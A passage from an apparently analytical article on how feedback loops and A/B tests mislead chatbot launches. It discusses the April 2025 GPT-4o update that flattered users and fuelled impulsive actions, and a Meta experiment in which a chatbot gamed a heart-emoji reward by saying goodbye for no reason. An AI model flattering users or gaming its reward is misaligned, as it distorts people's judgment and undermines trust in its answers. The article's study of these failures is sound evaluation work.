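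They propose a warning sign for companies that are gradually increasing a new version's traffic. If giving more traffic to the apparent winner lowers the average result over all users, the test may have picked the wrong version.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that engineers often test many small adjustments separately and then combine them in one model. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

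The combined model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests of ability and behavior, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, and several were concerned about its tone. None of the tests used to decide launches measured sycophancy, and the A/B test lacked the signals to show it in enough detail. OpenAI launched the update because users responded positively.

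*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The A/B test compared several candidate versions. Users preferred the answers of the winner, known internally as HH, and came back to it more often each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate users and keep conversations going.

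Complaints began as soon as HH was released. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided to withdraw it. The company changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the restored version, from March, was also sycophantic, but OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

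### Why the model flattered and why the tests missed it

OpenAI is more tentative about what caused the behavior than about which tests it ran, what they found and what they did not measure. Its "early assessment" is that each change had looked beneficial individually, but together they may have tipped the model toward sycophancy. It believes the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift.

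Two changes could pass separate tests and still fail together. Suppose half of the reference policy's answers flatter the user, β is 0.05, and the primary reward scores flattering answers 0.5 lower than other answers. By the formula for the optimal policy, only about one answer in 22,000 then flatters the user. Now suppose two changes each add 0.3 to the score of flattering answers. With either change alone, flattering answers still score 0.2 lower, and they make up 1.8% of all answers. With both changes, they score 0.1 higher and make up 88%. The changes add up in the reward, but flattery goes from rare to common when the total score difference turns positive. A test of either change alone would still have given a warning if it measured flattery, because the share of flattering answers rises about 400-fold.

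To find out whether this happened, OpenAI would need to retrain the model several times, leaving out one change each time (ablation). It reports no ablations in either of its two public accounts. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say that teams examined what went into HH and concluded that training had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked, but they give no figures. If the thumbs reward was new in HH, it cannot explain why the March version was also sycophantic.

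The closest published comparison comes from Meta. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict whether an answer would receive a heart emoji, and used its prediction as a reward. They made three chatbots that differed only in the weight of this reward, alongside fixed weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. Each chatbot then answered at least a million prompts from real users:

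| Weight on heart reward | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The safety scores fell too. Users often send a heart when they are saying goodbye, and at the highest weight the chatbot began ending conversations for no reason, in some cases saying goodbye on every turn. A team that judged only by hearts would have launched the version with the largest loss of helpfulness. The result also shows that a reward from users can distort a model even when nothing else in the recipe changes. The result is only indirect evidence about GPT-4o, because Han and colleagues used a different model and a different signal and did not measure sycophancy.

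OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, suggests another explanation, that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Users may enjoy flattery at first and tire of it later, which would make the results of a short A/B test look too favourable. But the testers noticed the problem before launch, and users complained within two days, so the behavior can be explained without slow adaptation. OpenAI published no data on how the test users' reactions changed.

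The best explanation of why the update reached the public is the lack of a good test for sycophancy. The evidence for this is direct, and such a test could have caught the behavior whatever its cause. The best-supported cause is too much weight on user feedback, though an interaction between the changes is possible but untested. Nothing in either account suggests that the two arms of the A/B test contaminated each other, so correcting for shared training data would probably not have changed the decision.

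### Raters and users change too

Even a perfectly isolated test relies on people's judgments, and a model's answers can change those judgments. Researchers had found by 2024 that RLHF can make human evaluators more error-prone. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) measured a related effect in an experiment on hypothetical conflicts between people, comparing sycophantic with non-sycophantic AI responses:

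| People's ratings | Baseline | Change with sycophantic response |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were right | 3.5 | +2.1 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 5.1 | −1.3 |
| Quality of the response | 4.9 | +0.6 |
| Willingness to use the AI again | 4.2 | +0.8 |
| Trust in the AI's performance | 4.7 | +0.5 |
| Moral trust in the AI | 4.4 | +0.6 |

The effect on people's view of the conflict was about three times as large as the effect on their rating of the response. A company that logged only the ratings would see a modest improvement and miss the larger shift in judgment behind it. The experiment shows that reading an answer partly shapes the verdict people give afterward. It does not show that raters' standards drift as training continues, because it compared people's reactions to different responses and did not follow the same people over many rounds.

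The increased willingness to return changes who supplies the feedback that the loop trains on. Suppose half of a chatbot's users like flattery and half do not, and both groups give equal amounts of feedback. If flattery makes the first group return 50% more often, that group will supply 60% of the feedback in the next round, even if nobody's tastes have changed. The next reward model will then favour flattery more.

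People also judge a new model against the one they are used to. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025, some users found the new model cold and felt they had lost a friend. Experts cited in the report considered GPT-5 safer. An A/B test run soon after such a switch measures the reactions of users who are used to the old model, and people who had never used it might react differently.

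### Designs that come closer to a full launch

Training each version on its own data removes one source of contamination, but each version then learns from less data than it would after launch. In a simple model that Brennan and colleagues analyse, an even split of users and data only halves the bias if each version's records are equally useful to both versions. In the headers loop, separating the data alone would not help, because raters who see answers from both groups would be equally weary when judging either, and the test would still show 22 points. If each version also had its own raters, each group would be a complete loop and the test would show the correct 15.

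A team can also keep some of the other version's records. *BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a system that bids for advertising space. Its filters drop a record if the two versions would have chosen very different adverts or if the new version would have bid much less. In a simulation, the best filter kept about a fifth of the other version's records. The model trained with that filter came closer to one that had served all the traffic itself than models trained on pooled or separate data did.

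They then ran a live test. They gave the new version all the traffic for two days to create a reference model, then split traffic evenly between the old and new versions for two days. Over three more days, they compared five frozen models, including the reference, to see which of the other four behaved most like it, not which had the lowest costs. The reference model's cost per click was 19.6 in local currency. The cost was 9.7 for the model trained on pooled data, 10.7 for the one trained on separate data, and 20.0 and 24.9 for two filtered models. The result is only suggestive, because the test covered a single advertiser and the uncertainty ranges overlap widely.

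Assigning whole communities or countries to one version keeps more of the feedback within each group. In simulations, Brennan and colleagues found that this reduced bias, though generally by less than separating the data did, and gave less precise estimates. It works best when people in different groups have little in common. A team training a chatbot would also need separate raters for each group.

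Rerunning the whole loop with and without the change, from the same checkpoint and with separate raters, comes closest to measuring a launch effect as defined, if the runs last as long as the forecast period. The team also needs to repeat each version several times, because each trained model is only one sample of what training can produce, however many people use it. If repeated comparisons vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as they did with separate data in Si's simulation, the team needs nine comparisons to get a standard error of 0.5 points. Reruns are therefore expensive, and they leave out real users' reactions unless the team recruits separate groups of users for them.

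A staged launch includes those reactions. Zheng and Zhao recommend comparing the estimated effect at different levels of traffic, including an even split. In the headers loop, the difference between the groups barely changes, from 23 points at 10% of traffic to 21 at 90%, and never approaches the full effect of 15 points. The share of answers with headers across all users is more useful, because it falls from 73% to 58% over the launch. Many companies keep a small group on the old version after launch, but here that group would have headers in about 79% of its answers, so comparing against it would overstate the launch's effect. The overall share also reflects the season, news events and anything else the company changes during the launch.

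A fixed panel of raters provides a measure that does not depend on who uses the product. The team should use the panel's verdicts only for measurement, because a panel that also trains the reward model becomes part of the loop. The raters' standards may still change over time, so the team should show them some of the same old pairs of answers at each stage, without saying which they are. If the verdicts on those pairs change, the raters' standards have changed. Comparing the panel with newly recruited raters would then help show whether exposure to the model caused the change.

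This check takes a lot of ratings. In the headers loop, raters choose the answer with headers in 62% of pairs before the launch and 66% after the loop has settled. To have an 80% chance of detecting that shift, the team would need about 2,800 independent comparisons at each stage.
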